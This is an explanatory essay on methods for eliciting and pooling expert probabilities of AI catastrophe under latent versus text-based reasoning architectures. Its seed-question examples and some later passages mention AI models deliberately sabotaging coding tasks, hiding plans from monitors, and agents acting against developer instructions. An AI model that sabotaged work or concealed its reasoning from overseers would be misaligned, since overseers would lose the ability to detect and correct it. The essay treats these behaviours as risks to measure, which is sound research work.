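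The designer had assumed that engineers would fix any problem after a few small accidents. Researcher A points out that hidden reasoning would also make those accidents harder to investigate, and the designer raises their estimate for latent reasoning from 10 to 15. Researcher A hears no persuasive argument and keeps the same estimates. The second-round estimates for latent reasoning still range from 15 to 200, but the panellists are now answering the same question, and the organisers have a written record of why they differ.

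If someone drops out after the first round, the organisers should probably leave that person's answers out of the final average. Including them made the reef groups slightly less accurate.

### Seed questions about architectures

Nobody will know the answer to the main question for years, if ever. Seed questions give the organisers some evidence about whose numbers to trust. In December 2026, they might write these:

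- Of the 20 highest-ranked open models on a named leaderboard on 1 December 2027, how many will not be pure transformers, meaning that at least half of their layers use something other than standard attention?
- What will be the greatest NLS depth of any open model released in 2027, by Sheffield and colleagues' method?
- We ran an open looped model on 500 maths problems with its usual number of loops, then with half as many. How many fewer did it solve?
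- We instructed DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 to sabotage the same 200 coding tasks and gave their outputs to one monitor. In how many more tasks did it catch Gemma 4?
- How many cases of an AI agent acting against its developer's instructions will a named public database record for 2027?

The organisers could run the loop and sabotage experiments beforehand and keep the results secret, so they could score those answers at once. Scoring the other answers would take about a year. A good seed question is one an expert can reason about but can't look up. Asking for the number of layers in a famous model would be a bad choice, because it tests memory or skill with a search engine.

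Relevant seeds are harder to find. EFSA distinguishes "domain" seeds, which measure the same kind of quantity as the real question, from "adjacent" seeds, which come from neighbouring fields. For a question about bacteria on chickens after a journey, organisers can use bacterial counts from past experiments as domain seeds. There is no comparable record of mass deaths caused by disobedient AI systems under either architecture, so every seed for the AI question is adjacent.

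The organisers can at best cover the steps between an architecture and the harm. The leaderboard and depth questions test whether someone understands which designs companies adopt. The loop experiment concerns how much a model gains from unwritten computation, and the sabotage experiment concerns whether a monitor detects a bad plan. The database question covers how often agents misbehave, but Jackson and colleagues report concerns about bias in such records, so it also tests how well experts guess what gets reported. None of the five covers the step from an undetected plan to 10,000 deaths, so an expert could do well on all of them and still be badly wrong about that step.

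Five seed questions would also be too few. EFSA calls for at least ten in each subfield, drawn from several studies, so a panel covering both design and safety would need twenty or more. It also says researchers still don't know enough about what makes a set of seed questions suitable.

### How good is the evidence that this works?

The reef study is useful because the researchers could check 13 of the 14 predictions within about seven months. Averaging a group's first answers cut the typical error score from 0.042 for an individual to about 0.032. The second round lowered the group score to 0.027, and by then six of the eight groups were more accurate than three-quarters of the individuals. The groups' 80% ranges contained the truth 69% of the time in the first round and 77% in the second, an improvement of one question out of 13.

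Most of the gain in accuracy came from having several people, and less came from the second round. When individuals changed a best estimate, they typically improved it about two-thirds of the time. When group averages changed, they improved only 52% of the time, although correcting a misread question sometimes made a very large difference. There was no control group that revised its answers without feedback, so some of the improvement may have come just from thinking again.

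*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* notes that IDEA also did well against prediction markets in early studies, and *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that IDEA groups accurately predicted which research findings would replicate. People who helped develop the protocol did much of this research. There is fairly good evidence that these steps help with questions that are answered within months, but very little evidence that they help with questions about rare disasters years away.

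Experts on AI architectures also have less data to draw on than volcanologists, who can study past eruptions, or food scientists, who can count bacteria. Jackson and colleagues say that experts struggle to give informed judgements without earlier data to calibrate on. Soares and colleagues expect a new technology to have fewer experts and more disagreement among them, and warn that elicitation may not be worth the effort when nobody knows enough to narrow the range.

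The designers who know most about the leading models often have to keep what they know secret from the rest of the panel, a problem that a food safety panel is less likely to face. A designer might give a low probability because of an unpublished safety test, and the others would see the number without the reason. Discussion couldn't do much to help them decide whether to defer to it or ignore it.

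The field also changes quickly relative to the time an elicitation takes. The reef elicitation took five weeks, during which little about the reef was likely to change. The public learned of Astra's looped design only days before its release. If news like that arrived between the two rounds, the organisers would struggle to tell whether the discussion or the news had changed people's minds.

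## How should the probabilities of several experts be combined?

An elicitation gives the organisers each expert's private answers, but the people choosing an architecture usually want one probability for each design. An opinion pool is a formula that combines several people's probabilities into one. Statisticians have proposed many, and *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) classifies those that existed by then. The choice of formula can change the combined probability more than the choice of architecture does.

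Suppose three experts answer the conditional questions about harm:

| Expert | Harm if models use latent reasoning | Harm if models reason in text |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 4% |
| B | 20% | 10% |
| C | 60% | 40% |

All three experts think latent reasoning is more dangerous than reasoning in text. They disagree far more about the general level of risk. C's figure for text is eight times A's figure for latent reasoning.

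### The average and the median

The linear pool is a weighted average:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ to pₙ are the experts' probabilities, and the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1. With equal weights, the three experts' pooled risk is 28.3% for latent reasoning and 18.0% for text. These are the probabilities held by someone who plans to pick one of the three experts at random and adopt that expert's view.

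Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, review a theorem showing that, when there are more than two possible outcomes, only linear pools meet two conditions. The first is that the group adopts its members' opinion when they all agree, and the second is that its probability for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event. The second condition prevents an organiser from shifting the group's answer on latent reasoning by adding other questions. But Dietrich and List think the linear pool is easier to defend as a fair procedure than as a good use of evidence.

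High answers dominate a linear pool when the risks are small. C contributes 20 of the 28.3 percentage points. If A's answer fell a hundredfold, from 5% to 0.05%, the pool would drop by less than two percentage points.

The median, or middle answer, is 20% for latent reasoning and 10% for text. It protects the result against a single misread question, like the one that ruined a group's average in the starfish study. But it ignores how far the other answers are from the middle. C could say 21% or 99% for latent reasoning and the median would stay at 20%.

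Medians also don't always add up to 100%. Suppose three experts divide their credence among three possible outcomes. One gives 60%, 30% and 10%, another gives 10%, 60% and 30%, and the third gives 30%, 10% and 60%. The median for each outcome is 30%, so the group's probabilities total only 90%.

### The geometric mean of odds

Another approach is to average the odds. With odds written as o = p/(1 − p), the pool multiplies the experts' odds together and takes the nth root:

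Pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

Pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

For latent reasoning, the three experts' odds are 0.0526, 0.25 and 1.5. Their geometric mean is 0.2702, which corresponds to a probability of 21.3%. For text, the pooled odds are 0.1456, a probability of 12.7%.

This rule suits a comparison of architectures because it preserves the experts' average view of the difference. Latent reasoning multiplies the odds of harm by 1.26 according to A, and by 2.25 according to both B and C. The geometric mean of those three multipliers is 1.86, which is also the factor by which the pooled odds differ. The linear pool gives a factor of 1.80. The gap is small here but can be larger when experts disagree more.

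The rule's weakness is its sensitivity to answers near zero. If A had said 0.01% for latent reasoning, the pooled risk would be 3.2%, whereas the linear pool would still give 26.7%. If any expert answered exactly zero, the pooled risk would be zero. Organisers who use this rule should ask for the reasoning behind any very small number, since people are seldom good at distinguishing one chance in a thousand from one in ten thousand.

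### Extremising, and experts who share sources

Both kinds of average can be too cautious. Dietrich and List imagine a panel of climate experts who each have private evidence that raised their probability for an event from a much lower starting figure to 0.9. The combined evidence supports a probability above 0.9, but any average of their answers is 0.9.

Extremising corrects for this by moving the pooled probability closer to 0 or 1. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) used data from more than 1,300 experts and a formula that raises the geometric mean of the odds to an adjustable power a. Any a above 1 extremises. Turner (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, reports that correcting each person's probabilities for past bias and then averaging them as log-odds improved the Brier score, a measure of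 squared error, by 26.7% over simple averaging.

Forecasters can choose a sensible value of a when they have many past questions with known answers. Nobody has such a record for AI disasters. The direction of the correction is also uncertain, because the usual formula pushes away from 50%. With a = 1.5 it would cut the three experts' risk for latent reasoning from 21.3% to 12.3%. That makes sense if they all started at 50% and their evidence then lowered it. If they started at 10%, their evidence raised the risk, and extremising should raise it further. A version that allows for the starting point is:

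Pooled odds = s × (G/s)^a

Here s is the odds the experts started from and G is the geometric mean of their current odds. Dietrich and List analyse two extreme cases. If all the experts have the same information but interpret it differently, geometric pooling is reasonable, so a = 1. If they share only a starting point and the rest of their information is separate, the group should multiply their evidence together, which for three experts means a = 3. Values in between are a rough compromise.

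| Value of a | Started at 50%: latent, text | Started at 10%: latent, text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same information) | 21.3%, 12.7% | 21.3%, 12.7% |
| 1.5 | 12.3%, 5.3% | 29.7%, 14.3% |
| 3 (separate information) | 1.9%, 0.3% | 61.5%, 20.0% |

The same three answers can therefore support a risk of 2% or 62% for latent reasoning, depending on assumptions that cannot be inferred from the answers. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) uses an election to illustrate this. Its model assumes that forecasters differ partly because they have read different articles or used different parts of the same one.

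AI researchers who study hidden reasoning read many of the same papers and forum posts. After a discussion round, they have also heard one another's arguments. Their information is therefore mostly shared, and *a* should be close to 1. A designer who knows unpublished test results is an exception. When only some members share information, Dietrich and List say that neither geometric pooling nor multiplication is correct, and that the group needs a more complicated formula.

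Shared sources cause a different problem in an ordinary average, because the same evidence is counted more than once. Suppose two more experts join the panel, and both rely on the same report as C and give the same answers. The linear pool for latent reasoning rises from 28.3% to 41%, although the newcomers add no information. Averaging C and the two newcomers first, then counting them as one expert, would keep it at 28.3%.

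If the errors of n equally good experts all have a correlation of ρ with one another, averaging them is only as useful as averaging this many independent experts:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.5, a panel of 15 is worth 1.9 independent experts, and no panel is worth more than 2. Organisers can't measure this correlation for questions about catastrophe, but they can ask each panellist which sources moved them most. Recruiting one person from a different research tradition may then help more than recruiting five from the same one. Grouping people by source requires judgement, though, because two researchers can read the same report and check its argument independently.

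### Cooke's performance weights

The pools so far have treated the three experts as equally reliable. Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who did better on the seed questions. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) explains how to calculate the weights.

The low value, median and high value that an expert gives for each seed question divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, the true values should fall in the bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these expected shares p₁ to p₄, and the actual shares over N seed questions s₁ to s₄. The mismatch is:

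T = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

An empty bin contributes zero. The calibration score is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom is at least as large as T. This is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

Suppose there are ten seed questions, and the true values fall in the experts' bins as follows:

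| Expert | True values in each bin | T | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| B | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 2.98 | 0.39 |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

C is badly overconfident. Six of the ten true values fell outside ranges that should have contained about nine of them.

An expert could be well calibrated by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke also scores information. For each seed question, the analyst takes the range from the lowest to the highest value that any expert gave, extends it if necessary to include the true value, and usually widens it by 10% at each end. If rₖ is the fraction of that range that bin k covers, the information score is the average over all the questions of:

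p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

Narrower ranges score higher. The expert's weight is then proportional to:

calibration score × information score, if the calibration score is at least α; otherwise 0

Say the information scores are 1.00 for A, 1.05 for B and 2.00 for C, and the cut-off α is 0.05. C gets no weight because its calibration score is below the cut-off. Multiplying calibration by information gives 0.83 for A and 0.41 for B, so A gets about two-thirds of the weight and B about one-third. The pooled risk is now 10% for latent reasoning and 6% for text. Even without the cut-off, C's high information score wouldn't have helped much, because calibration scores often differ by factors of hundreds or thousands and information scores rarely do.

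The cut-off is meant to encourage honesty, because with it experts who answer enough seed questions maximise their expected score by stating what they believe. The theory doesn't determine the cut-off's value, so the analyst tries different values and keeps the one that gives the pooled forecast the best score on the seed questions. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, questioned whether the scheme rewards honesty on each question and how well it works on questions that weren't used to set the weights.

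### Do the weights beat a plain average?

In early tests, performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 of 45 studies, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out two flaws in that comparison. The analysts tested the weights on the same seed questions they had used to set them, and they measured success by Cooke's own score, the product of calibration and information.

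Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, tested performance weights on questions that had not been used to set them. They used 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, on subjects from volcanoes to childhood obesity. In each study they set the weights with 80% of the seed questions, tested the pooled forecast on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split of that size. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least that favourable would be about 0.001.

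The combined score of performance weights was typically 1.44 times that of equal weights, down from 3.36 times when Colson and Cooke tested on the same questions. The ratio varied a lot between studies, and was below 0.5 in one of surgical procedures and above 7 in one of errors by flight crews.

The advantage of performance weighting came entirely from narrower ranges. On new questions, the performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration scores were only about 75% as high. Someone who mainly fears overconfidence might reasonably prefer equal weighting.

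Earlier cross-validations had disagreed. Clemen left out one seed question at a time and found that performance weights won in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke objects that this test is biased against his method, because leaving out a question shifts weight towards whoever got it wrong. In his example, which Colson and Cooke repeat, one expert says a coin lands heads 80% of the time, another says 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. Weighting the two by how well they fit the data gives a pooled probability of 50%. If the tester leaves out one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the pooled probability of tails drops to 32% just before it is tested on the missing tail.

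Colson and Cooke still used Cooke's combined score, so the complaint about that measure applies to their study too. Some evidence uses other measures. Colson and Cooke cite an analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues in which the true value was closer to the performance-weighted median than to the equally weighted one in 74% of test predictions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, compared both methods with averaging experts' medians. Pooling whole distributions with equal weights and then taking the median improved on that average by 46%, and adding performance weights raised the improvement to 65%, so most of the benefit was available without performance weights.

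The newest criticism is that the chi-square test assumes the seed questions are independent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that related questions can give a well-calibrated expert a very low score, because one surprise pushes many true values into the same bin. In a study of political violence, 21 seed questions carried about as much information as 11 independent ones, though that estimate depends on how the dependence is modelled. All 15 experts who answered every question had calibration scores below 0.001, yet the method gave one of them 98% of the weight.

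Such concentration is common. In Calleo's simulations, choosing the cut-off in the usual way gave almost all the weight to one or two experts, and the resulting forecasts were little or no better than a plain average on new questions. Without the cut-off, the weight was spread over more experts and the error was 13% to 19% lower than with equal weights. The experts were simulated, and some were deliberately made biased or overconfident, so the size of the gain may not carry over to real panels.

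The answers to seed questions about AI architectures are especially likely to depend on one another. If a leading laboratory published a cheap way to train recurrent models, this could raise both the number of hybrid models on a leaderboard and the greatest depth of any open model. Twenty such questions might provide only as much information as ten independent ones.

Even twenty independent seed questions would not cover the step from an undetected plan to mass deaths, and neither did the earlier examples. Yet the weights can determine the result. If A and C swapped their seed scores, C would get two-thirds of the weight and A none, and the pooled risk for latent reasoning would be 47% instead of 10%. A swing that large would be hard to defend on the basis of ten questions about leaderboards and test scores. Equal weights seem safer for the main result on this topic, with the performance-weighted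 figure beside it as a check.

A plain average relies on every panellist being at least minimally competent. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tested these rules on panels of language models and found plain averaging competitive when every member was strong, but fragile once unreliable members joined. Seed questions may be more useful for spotting a panellist who can't handle probabilities at all than for ranking the competent ones.

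### How pooling can reverse everyone's ranking

Suppose the organisers also ask how likely companies are to adopt latent reasoning. A says 90%, B says 50% and C says 10%. To see what the pooled opinion implies, let each expert imagine 1,000 futures and count the harmful ones.

| Expert | Latent futures | Harmful | Text futures | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 45 (5%) | 100 | 4 (4%) |
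| B | 500 | 100 (20%) | 500 | 50 (10%) |
| C | 100 | 60 (60%) | 900 | 360 (40%) |
| All three | 1,500 | 205 (13.7%) | 1,500 | 414 (27.6%) |

Every expert thinks latent reasoning is more dangerous, but text reasoning is twice as dangerous in the combined futures. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. It happens here because most of the latent futures come from A, who thinks AI is fairly safe whatever the design, and most of the text futures come from C, who thinks AI is dangerous whatever the design.

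For the bottom row, the organisers use a linear pool to average the joint probabilities, such as that of "companies adopt latent reasoning and harm follows", and then calculate the conditional probabilities from those averages. If they average the conditional probabilities directly, they get the earlier 28.3% and 18.0%, and both calculations are arithmetically correct.

Geometric pooling avoids the conflict because, as Dietrich and List show, it gives the same result whether people update on a piece of information before or after pooling. The same holds for supposing that companies have adopted latent reasoning, provided the organisers pool all four outcomes together (latent or text, with or without harm) and rescale them to add up to 1. The conditional risks are then 21.3% and 12.7%, whether the supposition is made before or after pooling.

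One reason to average the joint probabilities is that adoption would be evidence about which experts understand the field. If companies adopted latent reasoning, A's forecast would have been much better than C's, and a listener might reasonably trust A more about the danger too. But correctly forecasting adoption is weak evidence of being right about whether a hidden plan could kill people. The reason for averaging doesn't apply at all to a government deciding whether to ban latent reasoning, because a choice the government imposes doesn't show which expert was the better forecaster.

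The organisers should therefore decide which credences to pool before they see any answers, so that they can't choose whichever set gives the ranking they prefer. They should pool the conditional credences to compare architectures. For the overall chance of harm, they should pool the joint credences, which give 20.6%, the average of the three experts' own totals. Combining the pooled conditional risks with the pooled 50% chance of adoption would instead give 23.2%, which doesn't match that average.

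Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*, develop a related idea, in which a group first pools its opinions on "basic" events, and the pooled opinions then constrain the rest. For this topic, adoption and the risk under each design seem more basic than their combinations, because experts have separate reasons for each. The organisers should still report both sets of figures. A large gap between them, as here, is a sign that the experts who expect latent reasoning are not the ones who fear AI most.

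### When to show the disagreement

A pooled probability is most useful when the experts' answers cluster around one value and differ for many small reasons. The linear pool's 28.3% poorly describes a panel whose members said 5%, 20% and 60%, because none of them holds that view and a reader could mistake it for moderate agreement.

The difference matters most when the answers fall on opposite sides of a decision threshold. Suppose a regulator would restrict latent reasoning if the risk exceeded 25%. The linear pool is above 25%, while the geometric mean of odds and the median are below it, so the choice of formula would determine the policy. The regulator would learn more from hearing that one of the three experts put the risk far above 25% and the other two put it below.

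One way to keep the disagreement is to give the group a range of probabilities instead of a single one. *Opinion pooling*, a survey of the subject, discusses this as pooling through imprecise probabilities. For the three experts, the range would be 5% to 60% for latent reasoning and 4% to 40% for text. Reporting the range avoids implying that the experts agree, but a decision-maker often can't tell from it what to do.

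Reporting a separate range for each design also obscures the experts' agreement that latent reasoning is riskier. Every expert gave it the higher risk, and their multipliers for the odds run only from 1.26 to 2.25. But the two ranges overlap almost completely, so a reader might conclude that the panel had no idea which design was more dangerous. Publishing each person's two answers side by side, under a code name if necessary, would let readers see that the experts agree on which design is riskier and disagree twelvefold about the size of the risk.

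## How can a forecast be checked when the catastrophe may never be observed?

Combining a panel's answers produces one probability but doesn't show whether it is accurate. A weather service can compare hundreds of its forecasts with the weather that followed. Nobody can do this for forecasts of mass deaths caused by latent-reasoning models, because there have been none.

### Proper scoring rules

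A scoring rule gives a forecast a mark based on the probability stated and what then happened. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. The best-known rule comes from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, who worked on weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question it is:

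Brier score = (q − o)²

Here q is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the forecaster's real credence is p, her expected score is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Her answer doesn't affect the last term, and the term before it is smallest when q = p, so she does best by answering honestly. Some reasonable-looking scoring rules lack this property. If the organisers used the plain distance between q and o instead of its square, someone with a credence of 10% would do best by answering 0%.

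The logarithmic score is also proper:

Log score = ln q if the event happens, and ln(1 − q) if it doesn't

The Brier and log scores treat small probabilities very differently. For both, higher is better and the best possible score is zero. If the true chance of a disaster is 1%, a forecaster who says 0.01% scores on average less than 0.0001 Brier points below one who says 1%, so the Brier score hardly distinguishes them. The log score does, and it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% if the disaster happens.

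A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for reporting the probabilities they believe, but awarding a prize only to the top scorer can undo that incentive. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2025) proves that in such contests the best forecaster may gain by reporting more moderate probabilities than she believes, however many events the contest covers. Organisers who want honest answers should pay everyone according to their score.

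### How slowly rare events separate forecasters

Suppose harm follows in 10% of cases of some kind. One forecaster says 10% every time and another says 1%. The first forecaster's average advantage per case, in log score, is:

0.1 × ln(0.10/0.01) + 0.9 × ln(0.90/0.99) ≈ 0.1445

The advantage is measured in units called nats. Its sum over many cases is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability the first forecaster gave to the actual results divided by the probability the second gave to them. A ratio of 20 would be fairly strong evidence. Since ln 20 is about 3.0, reaching that ratio at 0.1445 nats per case takes 3.0/0.1445, or about 21 independent cases.

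That is only an average. In 11% of runs of 21 cases, no harm occurs, and the evidence favours the worse forecaster by about 7 to 1. With two harmful cases, the ratio is 16 to 1 in favour of the better forecaster. It passes 20 to 1 only with three or more harmful cases, which happens in about 35% of runs.

Smaller risks and smaller disagreements take more cases to test. If the true rate is 1% and two forecasters say 1% and 0.1%, it takes about 213 cases to reach a likelihood ratio of 20 in favor of the first. Herd's most generous estimate is that latent reasoning raises a risk from 10% to 20%. Even if that were exactly right, researchers would need about 67 independent worlds that had adopted latent reasoning to reach the same ratio against the view that it makes no difference.

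Real comparisons can need far more questions than this. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* compares two successive versions of Google's Gemini model on 1,417 forecasting questions. The newer version's Brier score was better by 0.009, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.016. The scores of the forecasters who say 10% and 1% differ by almost as much, 0.0081 points a question.

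Forecasts of a single catastrophe can't be scored against earlier cases, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be nobody left to pay. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, compares the payment problem to asking an employee how likely her firm is to go bankrupt next quarter. If the firm can pay her only if it survives, her best answer is 0%, whatever she believes. One advantage of asking about a threshold such as 10,000 deaths instead of human extinction is that the forecasters would probably survive to be paid.

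### Scoring people on related short-term questions

The simplest substitute for observing the catastrophe is to score experts on questions that will have answers soon, and trust the best scorers on the catastrophe too. Within an elicitation, these are called seed questions. Organisers can save money by checking only a random sample of the answers, because a proper scoring rule still rewards honest forecasts when they do. For example, they could ask experts to predict the results of twenty monitoring experiments, then run three chosen at random.

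Using short-term accuracy to judge long-run forecasts assumes that skill carries over from one to the other. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters predicted both near-term events and long-run risks to humanity. Once 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported that accuracy on them had almost no correlation with forecasters' long-run risk estimates. The organisers would therefore have learned little about whether the risk was high or low by giving more weight to the better short-term forecasters.

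This shows that good short-term forecasters disagree about the long term as much as everyone else does. Some of them may well be right, though nobody can tell which ones yet, so it doesn't prove that short-term skill is useless for long-term questions.

Researchers in some fields can wait 25 years to check a forecast, but a laboratory choosing the architecture of its next model can't. *Long range subjective probability* scores forecasts that specialists made in 1988 and 1997 about national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons. The last of those forecasts could not be scored until 2022.

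### Reciprocal scoring

Another substitute is to score forecasters on how well they predict each other's answers. Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed one such method, reciprocal scoring, for questions that can't be settled (*Reciprocal Scoring*, 2021). Organisers divide skilled forecasters into two groups that don't communicate. Each person predicts the other group's median answer and earns more the closer they get. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and answer honestly, the best way to predict its answer is to work out the truth.

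Karger and colleagues tested part of this idea on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities about three weeks ahead, such as the oil price and the number of COVID-19 cases in New York. The researchers told one randomly chosen group that its answers would be scored against the real outcomes, and another that its answers would be scored against the forecasts of 17 superforecasters. A control group expected no scoring. The typical error, measured in standard deviations from the control group's average (lower is more accurate), was −0.53 for people scored on outcomes, −0.52 for those scored on the superforecasters' answers and −0.34 for the control group.

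People scored on matching the superforecasters (the reciprocal group) tried about as hard as people scored on matching reality, and both groups beat the people with no incentive. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the group scored on outcomes (−0.51 against −0.61). Lehmann points out that the participants were predicting clearly better forecasters, which gave them a strong reason to aim for the truth. Experts predicting their equals might behave differently.

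Karger and colleagues also used the full method on a question without a checkable answer. In August 2020, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under each of 13 policies. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But together they expected 280,000 deaths in 2020 with no change of policy, and about 379,000 people died. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, and 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

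The two teams had made the same mistake about the level, and reciprocal scoring rewards shared mistakes. Their ranking of the policies is harder to judge. Later research supported their view that banning gatherings of more than 50 people did little, but several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had ranked as the best single policy.

Private knowledge would be a serious problem for a panel on AI architectures. Suppose a designer knows of an unpublished test in which a latent-reasoning model hid its plans unusually well. If she thinks the other group hasn't heard of it, she earns more by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues propose using large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This helps when the information is in an obscure article, but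 not when a company keeps it secret.

Forecasters can also earn the full prize with little effort if everyone on both teams copies a well-known figure, such as the 5% median from the AI Impacts survey. Karger and colleagues argue that a few conscientious forecasters can prevent this if the others know they are taking part. After the COVID-19 tournament, 12 of the 19 forecasters who answered an anonymous survey said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their reports typically differed from their beliefs by about 15%.

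Related methods also do well on questions with known answers. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) found that scoring forecasters against a stand-in for the outcome was competitive with ordinary scoring when there were few questions. *Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes* (Hege and Kutyniok, 2026) scored AI forecasters against other models' combined forecasts, and the results correlated strongly with real Brier scores. However, the formula for combining the forecasts mattered a great deal. Simple means and medians could do poorly, while averaging log-odds and then extremising worked consistently. That method may not transfer to AI catastrophes, because nobody knows which way to extremise those forecasts.

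A prediction market can also score forecasts against another forecast instead of the outcome. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that has some chance of closing after each forecast and pays most participants according to how close they came to the final one. The last forecaster has seen all the earlier forecasts, so her forecast can substitute for the outcome, but only if the earlier forecasters had useful information.

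### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, also works without knowing the outcome. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of the group will choose each answer. The NLP Metasurvey collected both kinds of response, but the truth serum also pays people according to this formula:

Score = ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

Here k is the answer the person chose, x̄ₖ is the share of the group that chose it, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of the shares that people predicted for it. The first part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second part rewards accurate predictions, where yⱼ is the share this person predicted for answer j.

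Suppose experts are asked whether latent reasoning would at least double the odds of a disaster. They all predict that 25% of the group will say yes, but 40% do. Those who said yes score ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47 for their answer, and those who said no score ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22.

Rewarding answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted encourages honesty if people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. A researcher who privately thinks latent reasoning is very dangerous has one more reason than her colleagues to believe that others think so too. She should therefore expect her view to be more common than the group predicts, and expect a larger reward for stating it.

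The proof assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs and differs only in what they have learned since, which is implausible for people who disagree as deeply as AI researchers do. It also needs a large group, while an expert panel might have 15 members. And as with reciprocal scoring, people can coordinate on dishonest answers that score as well as honest ones.

Most experiments haven't tested the formula itself. Researchers usually just tell people that honest answers will earn them the most, without explaining why. Lehmann reviews several such studies and finds that this statement does make answers more truthful. In one study, people making real donations gave away 44% of their earnings, while people answering hypothetically said they would give 77%. When people answering hypothetically were also given the statement, they said 47%. But an expert can be honest about the danger of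 latent reasoning and still be wrong. After reviewing more than 25 methods of this kind, Lehmann does not yet recommend any for use in science, policy or business.

### Forecasts about the architecture nobody adopts

A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. Of the two questions set out earlier, one supposes that the leading model in 2030 is much deeper than today's, and the other that it has roughly today's depth. At most one of these can happen, so at least one of each expert's answers will be void, and both will be if the model's depth falls between the two thresholds. Similarly, if companies keep their models reasoning in text, an expert who put the risk from latent reasoning at 60% will never find out whether that was too high.

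Experts also have less incentive to research a question that may be voided. An expert who gives latent reasoning a 10% chance of adoption has only a tenth of the usual incentive to research its dangers. The score is still proper, provided her answer doesn't affect which architecture companies adopt.

But the exercise may be meant to influence that choice. A regulator might plan to ban latent reasoning if the panel puts its risk above 25%. An expert who believes the risk is 20% but wants a ban can answer 90%, and if the ban follows, nobody will score that answer.

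Organisers can partly avoid void answers by asking about smaller events at individual companies. If one company adopts latent reasoning and another doesn't, forecasts of sabotage incidents per thousand agents can be scored for both designs. The companies will also differ in other ways, so the comparison won't isolate the effect of the architecture. Reciprocal scoring, which judges forecasters on how well they predict another group's forecast, avoids void answers altogether because that forecast exists whichever design companies choose.

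### Do such numbers mean anything?

Sceptics argue that a probability of AI catastrophe is just a feeling expressed as a percentage. A doctor who gives an operation a 2% risk can point to thousands of patients. A weather forecaster has no identical days to count, but she can check her forecasts against the weather every day. An AI researcher has neither comparable cases nor regular feedback, and may never have held a definite credence until someone asked for one.

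There is some evidence that people don't have firm credences about existential risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the public's estimates changed a surprising amount when researchers asked for odds instead of percentages. Firm credences shouldn't depend so much on the format. Experts may be less sensitive to it, but the AI Impacts surveys found that format had large effects on their answers too, at least for questions about dates.

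The lack of feedback is a more serious problem than the lack of a frequency. People make sensible judgements about unique events all the time, such as whether a particular merger will go through, and scores show that some people are better at it than others. But those people learned that they were good from feedback. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), which promotes reciprocal scoring, itself says that forecasting tournaments fit this subject badly because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find.

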